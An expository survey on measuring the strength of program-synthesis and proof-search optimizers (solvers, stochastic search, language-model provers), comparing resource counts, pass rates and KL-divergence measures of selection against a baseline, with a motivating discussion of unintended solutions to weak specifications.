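# Comparing the strength of solvers, stochastic search and language models in program synthesis and proof search

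## Optimizers, verifiers and the six axes of strength

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program that satisfies a formal description of what it should do. Proof search means automatically constructing a proof of a formally stated theorem. In both fields a separate program can check the result, so a machine can try many candidates and keep one that passes. The procedures that generate candidates otherwise differ widely. Some try possibilities in a fixed order, some make random edits to a candidate, and many of the recent ones are language models.

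In this setting, an optimizer is any procedure that looks for an output the checking program will accept. Optimizer strength is how hard the procedure pushes towards accepted outputs. Researchers report it in samples, search steps, minutes, tokens, training compute or model size, and they have no agreed way to convert one measure into another.

### Specifications and verifiers

A specification is the formal statement that an output must satisfy. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a program's specification as its intended behaviour written in a formal language. It gives the function's name and types, plus conditions on its inputs and outputs. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the conditions are preconditions, which a valid input must meet, and postconditions, which the output must then meet. In Lean, a language for formal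 mathematics, the specification is usually a theorem and the output is a proof of it.

The verifier is the program that checks an output against the specification and accepts or rejects it. Dafny turns the code and its conditions into logical formulas and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether formulas about things like integers and arrays can be true. Lean checks each proof step against the rules of its logic. A usable verifier also needs guards against shortcuts. Lean lets "sorry" stand in for a missing proof, so Bursuc and colleagues had to reject any output containing it.

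Acceptance shows that the output satisfies the specification, but not that the specification captures what its author wanted. An unintended solution is an output that the verifier accepts but that does not do what the author wanted. *DafnyCert* (2026) counts a specification as weak if two programs that both pass verification return different outputs on the same valid input. This test can reveal specifications that allow unintended solutions, but it also flags some harmless ones. For example, "return the position of a largest element" is weak because correct programs can return different positions when there are ties. In proof search, any valid proof of the right theorem will normally do, so the risk is usually that the formal theorem differs from the one its author had in mind.

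For example, a sorting specification is too weak if it requires only that the output list be in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list would satisfy it. A complete specification, like the one in *Loop invariants* (2012), also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements occurring the same number of times. An in-place sort cannot change the array's length, but without the permutation requirement it could still overwrite every element with zero. In practice, when Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful outputs by hand, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak.

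As an invented example, suppose a language model writes programs for the incomplete specification, and the verifier accepts a single draw with probability 0.001. Programs that sort correctly account for 0.0008 of this and programs like the empty-list function for the other 0.0002, so one accepted draw in five is unintended.

### How each family of optimizer works

Deterministic solvers commonly run a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, explains with a worked example. A learner proposes an expression that is correct on every example input collected so far. An SMT solver then checks the expression on all possible inputs. If the check fails, the solver returns an input for which the expression is wrong, and the loop adds that input to the examples.

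Their worked example is the maximum of two integers x and y. The specification requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of the two. The last condition plays the same role as the permutation clause in sorting. Without it, a program that returns the larger number plus one would pass. An enumerative solver tries expressions in order of size. It submits x, y, 1 and x + y in turn, and gets a counterexample each time. The fifth submission, "if x ≤ y then y else x", passes. The solver generated about 200 expressions in total, but most failed on the stored examples and never reached the slow check. A symbolic solver replaces enumeration with a second use of constraint solving. It encodes the unknown expression as variables and solves for one that fits the examples. *CVC4SY for SyGuS-COMP 2019* (2019) describes a later solver built on the same loop, with a fast mode that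 is essentially well-engineered brute force.

Stochastic search makes random edits to a candidate program instead of trying candidates in a fixed order. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) introduced STOKE, which speeds up short stretches of machine code. Its specification is the original program, which the new one must match on every input. STOKE randomly changes an instruction, changes an operand or swaps two instructions, then compares the program's cost before and after the edit. In the search for a correct program, the cost mainly counts wrong output bits on a set of test inputs. STOKE always keeps an edit that lowers the cost. It sometimes keeps one that raises the cost, with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows, which lets the search leave dead ends. In the variant that Alur and colleagues tested, where the cost is the number of failed examples,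 an edit that adds one failure is kept with probability exp(−0.5), or about 61%, at the default setting.

The formal check is too slow to run inside such a loop. Schkufza and colleagues measured well under 100 formal checks per second, against just under 500,000 test runs. STOKE therefore runs the formal check only when a candidate passes every test, and a failed check supplies a new test. Unlike a verifier's yes or no, the cost function gives partial credit, which can mislead the search. For example, if the correct program rounds its input up to the next power of two, a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. It scores as nearly right, though no sequence of small improvements leads from it to the correct program. An enumerative solver with unlimited time will reach any solution in its search space. STOKE gives up that guarantee in practice to handle programs too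 long to enumerate.

Language models enter in several ways. The simplest is to draw complete programs or proofs and send each one to the verifier.

A model can also guide the search through a proof tree. An unfinished Lean proof has open goals, and a command called a tactic turns a goal into zero or more new ones. Induction, for instance, splits a goal into a base case and an inductive step. In *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a small trained model suggests tactics for a goal, Lean runs them immediately, and the search discards those that fail. The same model estimates how much proof remains below each goal. The search uses these estimates to choose which branch to extend next, and updates them as results come back. The proof is complete when every branch has closed.

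A model can also run as an agent. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name, in which a general-purpose model edits a Lean file. Each edit triggers a compilation that returns errors and remaining goals. When the model submits the file, an external validator compares the proof with the original statement. If the validator rejects the proof, another model call summarizes the progress and failed approaches in the transcript, and work resumes from the current file. The loop ends when the validator accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

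### Baselines, pass rates and nats

The baseline distribution gives the probability of each possible output before any optimization. For a language model, it is the distribution produced by a fixed model, prompt and sampling setting. It is far from obvious what the baseline would be for a solver. The pass rate is the probability that the verifier accepts one draw from the baseline. In the sorting example it is 0.001, so on average one draw in a thousand gives an accepted program.

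Best-of-n draws n outputs from the baseline and keeps the one that scores highest. If the score is the verifier's verdict, best-of-1,000 on the sorting task returns an accepted program with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. In Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, a benchmark of university mathematics in Lean, GPT-5.4 scored 9.1% at pass@16 and 10.6% at pass@32. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore drew a larger number n of samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them:

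pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 100, the estimate for that problem is about 0.75.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. An event with probability 0.001 carries ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nats of information.

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far an optimized policy has moved from its baseline. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log ratio between the policy's probability and the baseline's:

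KL(policy ‖ baseline) = Σ policy(x) · ln [ policy(x) / baseline(x) ]

If the baseline chooses between two programs with equal probability and training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If training removes one program, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Best-of-n also has a divergence in nats, equal to ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two outputs tie, so nats are a candidate for a common unit.

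### The six axes

Published results describe optimizer strength along six axes, and not every axis exists for every family.

| Axis | What it counts | Deterministic solver | Stochastic search | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample count | candidates tried | yes, but not random draws | edits proposed, or restarts | independent attempts |
| Search depth | successive steps that build on one another | expression size, or rounds of counterexamples | edits in one chain | tactics in a branch, or agent turns |
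| Wall-clock compute | running time on given hardware | yes | yes | yes |
| Inference tokens | text processed and generated | no | no | yes |
| Training compute | arithmetic operations spent on learning | none in the solvers above | only with learned proposals | yes |
| Model scale | number of parameters | no | only with learned proposals | yes |

Even sample count is ambiguous. In the run on the maximum of two integers, the enumerative solver generated about 200 expressions, stored about 80 and submitted 5 to the SMT solver, and any of these figures could count as the number of candidates tried. For language models, the size of an attempt varies. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt allows up to 16 revisions of a proof plan for the prover Goedel-Architect and 50 agent iterations for AxProverBase, yet both are reported as pass@1. Some accepted proofs from h1, also counted as single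 attempts, took as many as 1,123 rounds of reflection or 95 hours of active work.

Search depth is meaningful only where later steps build on earlier ones. Kripner and Straka separate one-shot provers, which can use extra compute only by running more copies in parallel, from any-time provers, which improve as a single search runs longer. A budget for an any-time prover often mixes depth with breadth. Yuan and colleagues give tree-search budgets as N × S × T, where N is the number of independent attempts, S is the number of tactics sampled per expansion, and T is the number of rounds of expansion. Two of their provers ran at 1 × 32 × 100, which allows 3,200 sampled tactics but does not determine the depth of the search, because 100 expansions can follow one long branch or spread over many short ones.

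Wall-clock compute is the only axis that all three families clearly share. STOKE had 30 minutes for each phase on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines. Alur and colleagues stopped their solvers after 5 minutes, and Yuan and colleagues stopped the coding agent Codex after 10. But an old processor and a data-centre accelerator do different amounts of computation in a minute, so elapsed time means little unless the hardware is also specified.

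Tokens are easy to count, but they don't all cost the same. Moalla and colleagues estimate that an output token can cost up to 100 times as much as a cached input token, so they compare systems in dollars.

Training compute totals depend on whether they include pretraining. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof from scratch and put its total at roughly a ninetieth of that of HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier prover of the same type. They also note that reported budgets for provers built on an existing language model tend to omit its pretraining, which they put at around 10^24 operations for one group of provers. Stochastic search can also involve training. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) replaced STOKE's fixed probabilities for choosing edits with ones learned by gradient descent, so that the search found good programs sooner within a fixed number of steps.

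Model scale is easy to state but hard to isolate, because a larger model also uses more computation for every token it generates. For example, Kripner and Straka quote scores of 82.4% and 86.1% on the olympiad-style benchmark MiniF2F for versions of one prover with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but these versions also differ in computation per token.

### What a common scale would be for

People could want a common scale for three different jobs, and a measure may do one of them well and fail at the others.

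One is ranking, which means saying which of two optimizers is stronger. Alur and colleagues ranked solvers by running them on the same problems and comparing times. Their enumerative solver beat their stochastic one on all but two benchmarks. Sketch, an older and more finely tuned symbolic system, found search functions for sorted arrays of up to 7 elements, while the enumerative solver stopped at 4. But the enumerative solver did better than Sketch on the bit-manipulation puzzles, so a ranking may hold only for a given set of problems.

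Conversion requires more, such as knowing how many independent samples are worth one deeper search or how much extra training replaces a tenfold increase in attempts. It is needed to compare the results in Yuan and colleagues, where a table lists a tree search with 3,200 sampled tactics beside provers with 32 or 128 complete attempts and reports a single accuracy for each.

Prediction is the most ambitious use of a scale. We would use an optimizer's position on a predictive scale to forecast how often it will return an accepted output on a new task, and how often that output will be unintended. In the sorting example, we would have to forecast whether the unintended share stays at one in five, rises or falls as the optimizer gets stronger.

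The main reason to want a shared scale of strength is to study unintended solutions. A common worry is that stronger optimizers exploit gaps in specifications more often than weaker ones. The natural test is to plot the frequency of unintended solutions against optimizer strength. Each family could have its own plot and its own measure of strength, such as edits for STOKE and tokens for an agent. Testing whether a solver and a language model of equal strength produce unintended solutions equally often requires a unit of strength that applies to both.

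There are four main views on what that unit should be. The first is to measure strength by the resources used, whether operations, time, tokens or money. The second is to measure, in nats, how strongly an optimizer selects relative to a baseline distribution. The third is to measure only what the optimizer achieves, for example by the number of baseline samples needed to match its success rate, called the effective sample count. The fourth, sceptical view is that the axes differ in kind, so any single number hides important differences and researchers should report several numbers.

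## The case for counting resources

The most direct way to measure how strongly a system optimizes is to record the time and money it uses. Every solver, stochastic search and language model runs on hardware that requires both, so this measure applies to all of them, however they work internally. It also doesn't need a baseline distribution, which an enumerative solver may not have.

We can also measure the resources an optimizer uses when it fails. If a prover works for a day and finds nothing, its success rate on that problem is zero whether it searched well or badly, but we still know how much compute it used. Resource use can also be added across the parts of a system. The total for h1 is what the model that edits the proof uses plus what the model that summarizes failed attempts uses, but their success rates can't be added as simply.

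A verifier strengthens the argument. Once it accepts an output, further search cannot undo that success, so a larger budget never reduces the number of problems that an optimizer solves from a fixed set. Ranking one optimizer's runs by budget therefore never contradicts ranking them by success. Comparing different optimizers is harder because it requires a unit of budget that works for all of them.

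### Time and steps in solvers

Solver researchers usually count CPU time, the total time that all processor cores spend on a task. Each of STOKE's 30-minute phases ran on 40 dual-core machines, which came to 40 core-hours. The annual competition for SMT solvers gives both a sequential and a parallel score. The sequential score counts a problem as solved only if the CPU time stays within the limit. The parallel score applies the limit to elapsed time instead, so it rewards solvers that spread their work over many cores.

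Solvers often run out of time, so a competition also needs a rule for scoring unsolved problems. The SAT Competition tests programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It has scored them by PAR-2, their average runtime with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit.

The choice of penalty can decide which solver wins. In an invented example, two solvers attempt four problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. Solver A finishes three of them in 100, 200 and 300 seconds and fails on the fourth. Solver B finishes all four in 2,000 seconds each. PAR-2, which counts a failure as twice the limit, gives A an average of 2,650 seconds and B an average of 2,000, so B wins. If a failure counted only as the limit itself, A would average 1,400 seconds and win. Such a score is not a pure count of resources, because it also depends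 on how heavily failures are penalized.

Running times also vary between machines, and even between runs on the same machine, so a proof that passes on a fast laptop may time out on a busy server. Z3, the SMT solver that Dafny normally uses, can count its basic steps instead. The count is the same on any machine if the Z3 version, the input and the random seed are the same, so a user can set a step limit that gives the same verdict on the laptop and the server. But the solver cvc5 has its own counter with its own weights, and nobody has a principled way to convert one solver's count into the other's, let alone into tokens.

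### Attempts and search budgets

Papers on language-model provers have mostly counted attempts, which hides large differences between systems such as Goedel-Architect and AxProverBase. Even a single system can produce very different results that are all labeled pass@1, meaning one attempt per problem. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.5 on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, and made one attempt per problem under each of two caps. h1 solved 87.5% of the problems at an average of $5.28 per problem with the lower cap, and 99.7% at an average of $9.17 with the higher one.

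The tree-search budget N × S × T is more informative, but it is still an upper limit, because the search stops at the first success. It is also measured in single tactics, which makes it hard to compare with a count of complete proofs.

A budget with a larger number can allow fewer tokens, as a rough calculation with the settings in Yuan and colleagues shows. Two of their provers had a budget of 3,200 tactics. If each tactic were limited to 24 tokens, as in NanoProof, that budget would allow at most 76,800 generated tokens. Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens for a complete attempt, so 32 attempts could use about 262,000 tokens and 128 attempts more than a million.

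Correction rounds complicate the count further. In the same benchmark, the MA-LoT framework has a budget written as 16 + 8 × 2, for 16 initial proofs, 8 correction samples per proof and a search depth of 2. Goedel-Prover-V2 received 32 initial attempts, then two rounds of correction with two samples each. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler convention, in which every generated proof counts as one unit whether the model wrote it from scratch or repaired an earlier failure. This is fairly reasonable for their system because a repair prompt contains only the latest failed proof and its error messages, so it doesn't grow with every round. In an agent that keeps its full history, a late repair can require the model to process far more text than an early one.

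### Tokens and dollars

Counting tokens fixes the problem of unequal attempts, but researchers must then decide which tokens to count. A model generates output tokens one at a time, while a provider can store the results of processing a repeated input and charge less to reuse them. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a million output tokens cost $0.28 and a million cached input tokens cost $0.0028, a hundredfold difference. For most of the other models in the price list that Moalla and colleagues use, the ratio is between 40 and 80.

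Agents differ widely in their mix of input and output tokens. In one comparison, AxProverBase, which regenerates the complete proof after each round of feedback, cost $17.39 per problem, and output made up 89% of that. The agent h1, which makes small edits in a growing context, cost $9.00 per problem, and output made up 34%. At least 74% of h1's input came from the cache, compared with at most 0.5% of AxProverBase's.

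Some researchers count only output tokens. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, for a system that breaks a theorem into lemmas and samples proofs of each. They suggest weighting tokens by parameter count if a system uses models of different sizes. Counting only output tokens is sensible when every attempt uses similar prompts, as in their system, but it would miss most of the resources used by an agent like h1.

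They also treat the cost of running Lean as negligible. Moalla and colleagues leave it out of their dollar figures for h1 too, because they calculate those from token use. This is usually harmless, but all sixteen of h1's attempts on one open problem, Erdős 125, ended because Lean ran out of time. The omission would be serious for stochastic search, since STOKE's design follows from the slowness of the formal check.

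### Charging for failed runs

An average cost depends heavily on what happens to the failures. Moalla and colleagues set a budget B for each problem and record two numbers for each problem i: the cost aᵢ at which the verifier first accepted a proof, which is infinite if it never did, and the total cost cᵢ. They then report

problems solved = number of problems with aᵢ ≤ B

average cost = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, B)

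where n is the number of problems, including the unsolved ones.

Suppose a prover solves one problem for $2, solves another for $8 and gives up on a third after $20. With B = $10, it solves two problems, and the average cost over all three is ($2 + $8 + $10)/3, or $6.67. The average over successes alone is $5. With B = $5, it solves one problem, the average over all three is $4, and the average over successes is $2. Counting only successes makes a prover look cheaper when it gives up early on difficult problems.

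The rule resembles a runtime score that counts each failure as the time limit rather than twice the limit. But Moalla and colleagues report the number of solved problems separately, so they don't have to decide how many dollars a failure is worth.

Other published costs follow different conventions. The figures for Goedel-Architect are totals for the entire benchmark, those first published for Aleph Prover are costs per solved problem, and Numina's is a spending cap. For Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, the published figure is an average cost per success, which is undefined for a problem the system never solves. To compare h1 with it, Moalla and colleagues had to leave out Erdős 125, on which h1 always failed. On the five remaining problems, h1 had a success rate of 82.5%, at a cost of $121 by that convention and $138 with failed searches included.

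A few hard problems can dominate the average cost, even when it includes every failure. After h1 had solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems with GPT-5.5, Moalla and colleagues ran eight more attempts on each of the last two, using corrected statements. Seven attempts succeeded on one problem, and a single attempt succeeded on the other. If all eight attempts run in parallel and stop when the cheapest successful one finishes, these two problems raise the average across the benchmark from $9.17 to $17.86. If every attempt runs to its end, the average is $20.99.

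### Converting hardware time into operations

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. A TFLOP is a trillion of them. When developers publish only the hardware and running time, an outsider can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the time by the hardware's rated speed. The price of using a model reflects its training computation only to the extent that the provider recovers the cost of training through that price.

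Kripner and Straka do this to compare their prover NanoProof with AlphaProof, an earlier and much stronger system from Google DeepMind. They start from 302,010 TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's specialized chips, and a rating of 918 TFLOPs per second:

302,010 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 918 TFLOPs per second ≈ 2.4 × 10^13 TFLOPs

This is 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The TPU-days come from four stages.

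| Stage of AlphaProof | TPU-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | 10 | under 0.01% |
| Translating problems into Lean for training | 100,000 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 26% |
| Extra training for each test problem, 500 × 244 | 122,000 | 40% |

The largest item is the compute AlphaProof uses when it continues to learn while working on a particular problem. This takes 500 TPU-days, which Kripner and Straka multiply by the 244 problems in the MiniF2F test set, so the total depends on the length of the test. On a test of 24 problems, the total would be about 192,000 TPU-days, though the prover would be just as strong on each problem. For comparing optimizers, it would be clearer to report the fixed compute of about 180,000 TPU-days separately from the 500 per problem.

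NanoProof's total compute is 3.8 × 10^8 TFLOPs, with 7.3 × 10^7 for supervised training, 2.5 × 10^8 for reinforcement learning and 6.1 × 10^7 for the final evaluation. AlphaProof's total is about 63,000 times as large. The extra training for a single AlphaProof test problem takes about 4 × 10^10 TFLOPs, roughly 100 times NanoProof's total.

However, the two totals don't cover the same things. NanoProof learned from about 97,000 formal statements that another group had produced by automatic translation, and Kripner and Straka could not include the computation used for that work because it was undisclosed. If we remove the corresponding stage from AlphaProof's total, the ratio falls to 42,000. If we count only AlphaProof's reinforcement learning, it falls to 17,000. Kripner and Straka also leave out preliminary experiments and count only one reinforcement-learning run, although they chose the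 final model from three. Adding the other two runs would bring NanoProof's total to about 8.8 × 10^8 TFLOPs. AlphaProof still used vastly more computation, but differences like these would undermine a claim that one system used two or three times as much as another.

Hardware ratings introduce another error. Some manufacturers publish a "sparse" rating, which a chip can reach only when the numbers it multiplies include zeros in a fixed pattern, as well as a lower "dense" rating for ordinary use. The full list in Kripner and Straka appears to mix the two. Its figure of 312 TFLOPs per second for Nvidia's A100 matches the dense rating, while its 1,671 for the H100 NVL matches the sparse rating, which is about double the dense one. The comparison with AlphaProof avoids this error because it uses only the ratings for the TPU, the A100 and AMD's MI250, which appear to be dense.

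More generally, chips rarely reach even their dense rating, and large training runs often achieve roughly a third to a half of it. Multiplying time by rated speed therefore measures the capacity a project occupied, including idle capacity. For another system, BFS-Prover, Kripner and Straka instead estimate the operations used to pretrain its base model, using the common approximation of six operations per parameter per training token. With 7 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.6 × 10^11 TFLOPs. If the hardware ran at 40% of its rated speed, multiplying time by rated speed would give a figure two and a half times as high for the same training run.

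Counting floating-point operations also measures the resources of some optimizers much better than others. Kripner and Straka treat the two computers that ran Lean as negligible, which is fair in this unit because general-purpose processors do comparatively little floating-point arithmetic. But by this measure, an enumerative solver that ran for a year would also have used almost nothing. Money is the only unit discussed here that can combine a solver's processor time and a language model's tokens into one total.

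### Elapsed time and total work

In September 2026 OpenAI found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours during the run. OpenAI also reports a smaller success on the related Euler equations, which omit viscosity, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours.

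The Navier–Stokes run lasted less than twice as long as the Euler run, but if all the agents were active throughout, it took about 176 times as many agent-hours. The Euler run took about 5,000, and the Navier–Stokes run, with 10,000 agents over 88 hours, took about 880,000. The true Navier–Stokes total is probably lower, because the 88 hours began when the first agents launched and some of the 10,000 may have started later.

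Token counts give a partial check. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes. Over 880,000 agent-hours, that is about 41 tokens per second per agent, a plausible speed for a model that is writing most of the time. The internal model had no public price, but at the $30 per million output tokens that Moalla and colleagues list for GPT-5.6 Sol, the output alone would have cost $3.9 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives a consistent figure, quoting company executives who put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

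The run also shows that a resource count depends on what is included in the search. OpenAI launched its agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others, and they used about 300 billion output tokens in total. A count for the Navier–Stokes proof alone might be 130 billion, but a count for trying a list of famous problems until one is solved should include all 300 billion. Expressing the finished proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

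Elapsed time is useful because it measures how long people have to wait for a result. It can also limit what a search can do, because 10,000 agents working for an hour cannot carry out a chain of reasoning that needs 88 hours of successive steps. But a report that uses elapsed time to measure effort should always give the number of machines or agents running in parallel.

### Objections

One objection is that prices and hardware change. An unmodified prover's strength does not change when its provider halves the price of tokens. Prices also reflect business decisions. The price list in Moalla and colleagues gives the same rates for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, so a dollar bought the same number of tokens from each even though the models differ.

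A good practical answer to this objection is to apply one fixed set of prices to everything, as economists do when they compare incomes across years. Moalla and colleagues do roughly this. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on their own machines, so they had no bill, and priced its tokens at published rates from April 2026. They also had to estimate how much of the input a provider would have cached, which they put at about 92%. Fixing prices makes results reproducible, but it doesn't make the prices meaningful, since a different but equally reasonable price list could reverse a close comparison between a system that mostly processes input and one that mostly generates output.

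Undisclosed compute is harder to deal with. Moalla and colleagues would prefer to compare floating-point operations, but the companies behind closed models rarely disclose the information needed to calculate them. Yuan and colleagues submitted each problem to Aristotle, a commercial proving agent, and waited up to 30 minutes without being able to see the computation. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose developers did not publish a compute budget, Kripner and Straka use an estimate of about 10^13 TFLOPs based on the model's size and training method. The claim that resource use can be observed therefore holds mainly for those who run the computation. Outsiders can observe it least in commercial systems, which include some of the strongest optimizers.

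The most serious objection to counting resources is that it counts wasted effort as strength. A program that resubmits the same rejected proof for an hour uses as much time as one that searches intelligently, but has no chance of success. Real optimizers waste effort in less obvious ways. Li and colleagues ran the prover Kimina with 64, 128 and then 256 samples for each PutnamBench problem, and it solved 10 problems every time.

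Rögnvaldsson and colleagues offer a cleaner example, because they reduced waste on purpose. Their system makes two attempts at a theorem or lemma. If both fail, a small statistical model estimates the chance that another attempt will succeed, using signs such as how often the same errors recur. The system tries again only if that chance justifies the expected cost. Otherwise, it abandons its current plan for the proof. On 85 PutnamBench problems, it reached the same accuracy as a fixed schedule while spending 28.9% less on average. If spending were the measure of strength, the fixed schedule would count as about 1.4 times as strong, despite having the same accuracy.

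Defenders of resource counts can reply that the counts are meant for comparisons in which everything else stays fixed. With the same model, software and problems, a larger budget makes a search stronger, or at least no weaker. Moalla and colleagues largely make comparisons of this kind, keeping the model fixed when they compare software and the software fixed when they compare models. But they plot cost on one axis and solved problems on the other. With Gemini 3 Flash and the same cap of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 problems and AxProverBase solved 18. The difference in how strongly the two systems pushed towards accepted proofs appears only in the number solved, not in the budget.

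## The case for measuring selection against a baseline distribution

We can also measure an optimizer by how unusual its outputs are, regardless of its budget. Suppose only one in a million programs sampled directly from a language model is at least as good as a particular program. An optimizer that reliably returns programs that good is selecting very strongly, whether its search takes a second or a year.

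### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure of this kind in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He had heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and objected that these are resources the system uses rather than results it achieves.

The measure requires an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and a baseline distribution that describes what would happen without optimization. The score of an outcome x is

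bits(x) = log₂ [ 1 / P(a baseline draw is at least as good as x) ]

The probability in this formula is called the tail probability. A natural logarithm in place of log₂ gives the score in nats.

For example, suppose the baseline draws one of eight correct programs with equal probability, and we rank the programs by speed. An optimizer returns the second fastest. Two of the eight programs are at least that fast, so a random draw does at least as well with probability 1/4, and the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. The fastest program would score 3 bits, and the slowest would score 0 because every draw is at least as good.

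An optimizer may return different outputs on different runs, so Matt MacDermott's 2023 review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, averages the score over the outputs. In the sorting example, where the pass rate is 0.001, every accepted program scores ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats and every rejected one scores 0. An optimizer that succeeds half the time therefore averages about 3.45 nats.

Scores add across independent problems, as we would want from a unit. If the baseline proves one theorem with probability 1/100 and another with probability 1/1,000, it proves both with probability 1/100,000. An optimizer that proves both scores 4.6 + 6.9 = 11.5 nats.

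### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n gives the clearest link between the number of samples and the number of nats. The derivation assumes that scores vary continuously, so no two outputs tie.

We give each output a quantile u, which is the share of baseline draws that score lower. The quantile of a single baseline draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a constant density of 1.

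Best-of-n keeps the draw with the highest quantile. The winner falls below u only if all n independent draws do, so

P(winner's quantile ≤ u) = u^n

Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

density(u) = n · u^(n−1)

With n = 10, the density is 10 at the top and about 0.02 at the median, so best-of-10 makes the best outputs ten times as likely as under the baseline and median outputs about a fiftieth as likely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) obtains the same density for an output that is itself a random number between 0 and 1.

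The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of this density divided by the baseline density of 1:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]

Here E[ln u] is the average of ln u over winners. Integration by parts gives

E[ln u] = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du = [u^n · ln u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = −1/n

and substituting this into the previous line gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

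The result holds for the outputs as well as their quantiles. Best-of-n selects by rank alone, so it changes an output's probability by a factor that depends only on that output's quantile.

| n | ln n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence in nats | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

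Best-of-n selection gives ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, up to 1 nat less than the ln n from drawing only from the top 1/n of the baseline. The difference arises because the best of n draws often falls outside the top 1/n, about 37% of the time for large n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound when draws can tie.

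In *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao use KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization. In tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before its outputs began to worsen by the true objective. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to move as far, though they warn that nats from different methods are not always equivalent.

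### Trained policies and tree searches

Computing the exact KL divergence of a trained model from the baseline would require summing over every output the trained model could produce, which is impossible in practice. Researchers instead estimate it from the trained model's samples. For each sampled proof, they add up the log probabilities that each model assigns to the tokens. Subtracting the baseline's total from the trained model's gives the log ratio for that proof. The estimate is the average log ratio over many samples.

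Suppose three sampled proofs have log probabilities of −40, −35 and −50 under the trained model, and −52, −41 and −48 under the baseline. The log ratios are 12, 6 and −2, and their mean gives an estimated KL divergence of 5.3 nats. The last log ratio is negative because training made that proof less likely. With few samples, negative log ratios can make the estimate negative, even though the true KL divergence cannot be.

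*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes a way to reduce this noise. At each position in a sampled text, both models give a probability to every possible next token, so we can compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions. Suppose the trained model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the baseline gives them 50% each. The simple method records 0.59 or −1.61 nats at that position, depending on which token was sampled, while the improved method always records their weighted average, 0.37.

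The samples have to come from the trained model itself. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which computes a non-negative variant of the estimate, averaging over text from any other source does not estimate either model's divergence from the other. A collection of human proofs therefore could not replace these samples.

The same definition can compare a tree search with the model that guides it. For a prover like NanoProof, the baseline is what happens if the model proposes one tactic for each goal, without any search, until it completes the proof or Lean rejects a step. The baseline probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its tactics. For a proof with five tactics, these might be 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.001. If the search always returns this proof, its divergence from the guiding model is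 ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If it returns this proof half the time, and otherwise a proof with a baseline probability of 0.0001, the divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.0001) ≈ 7.4 nats

If some runs fail, we can count "no proof" as one more possible output of both the search and the baseline.

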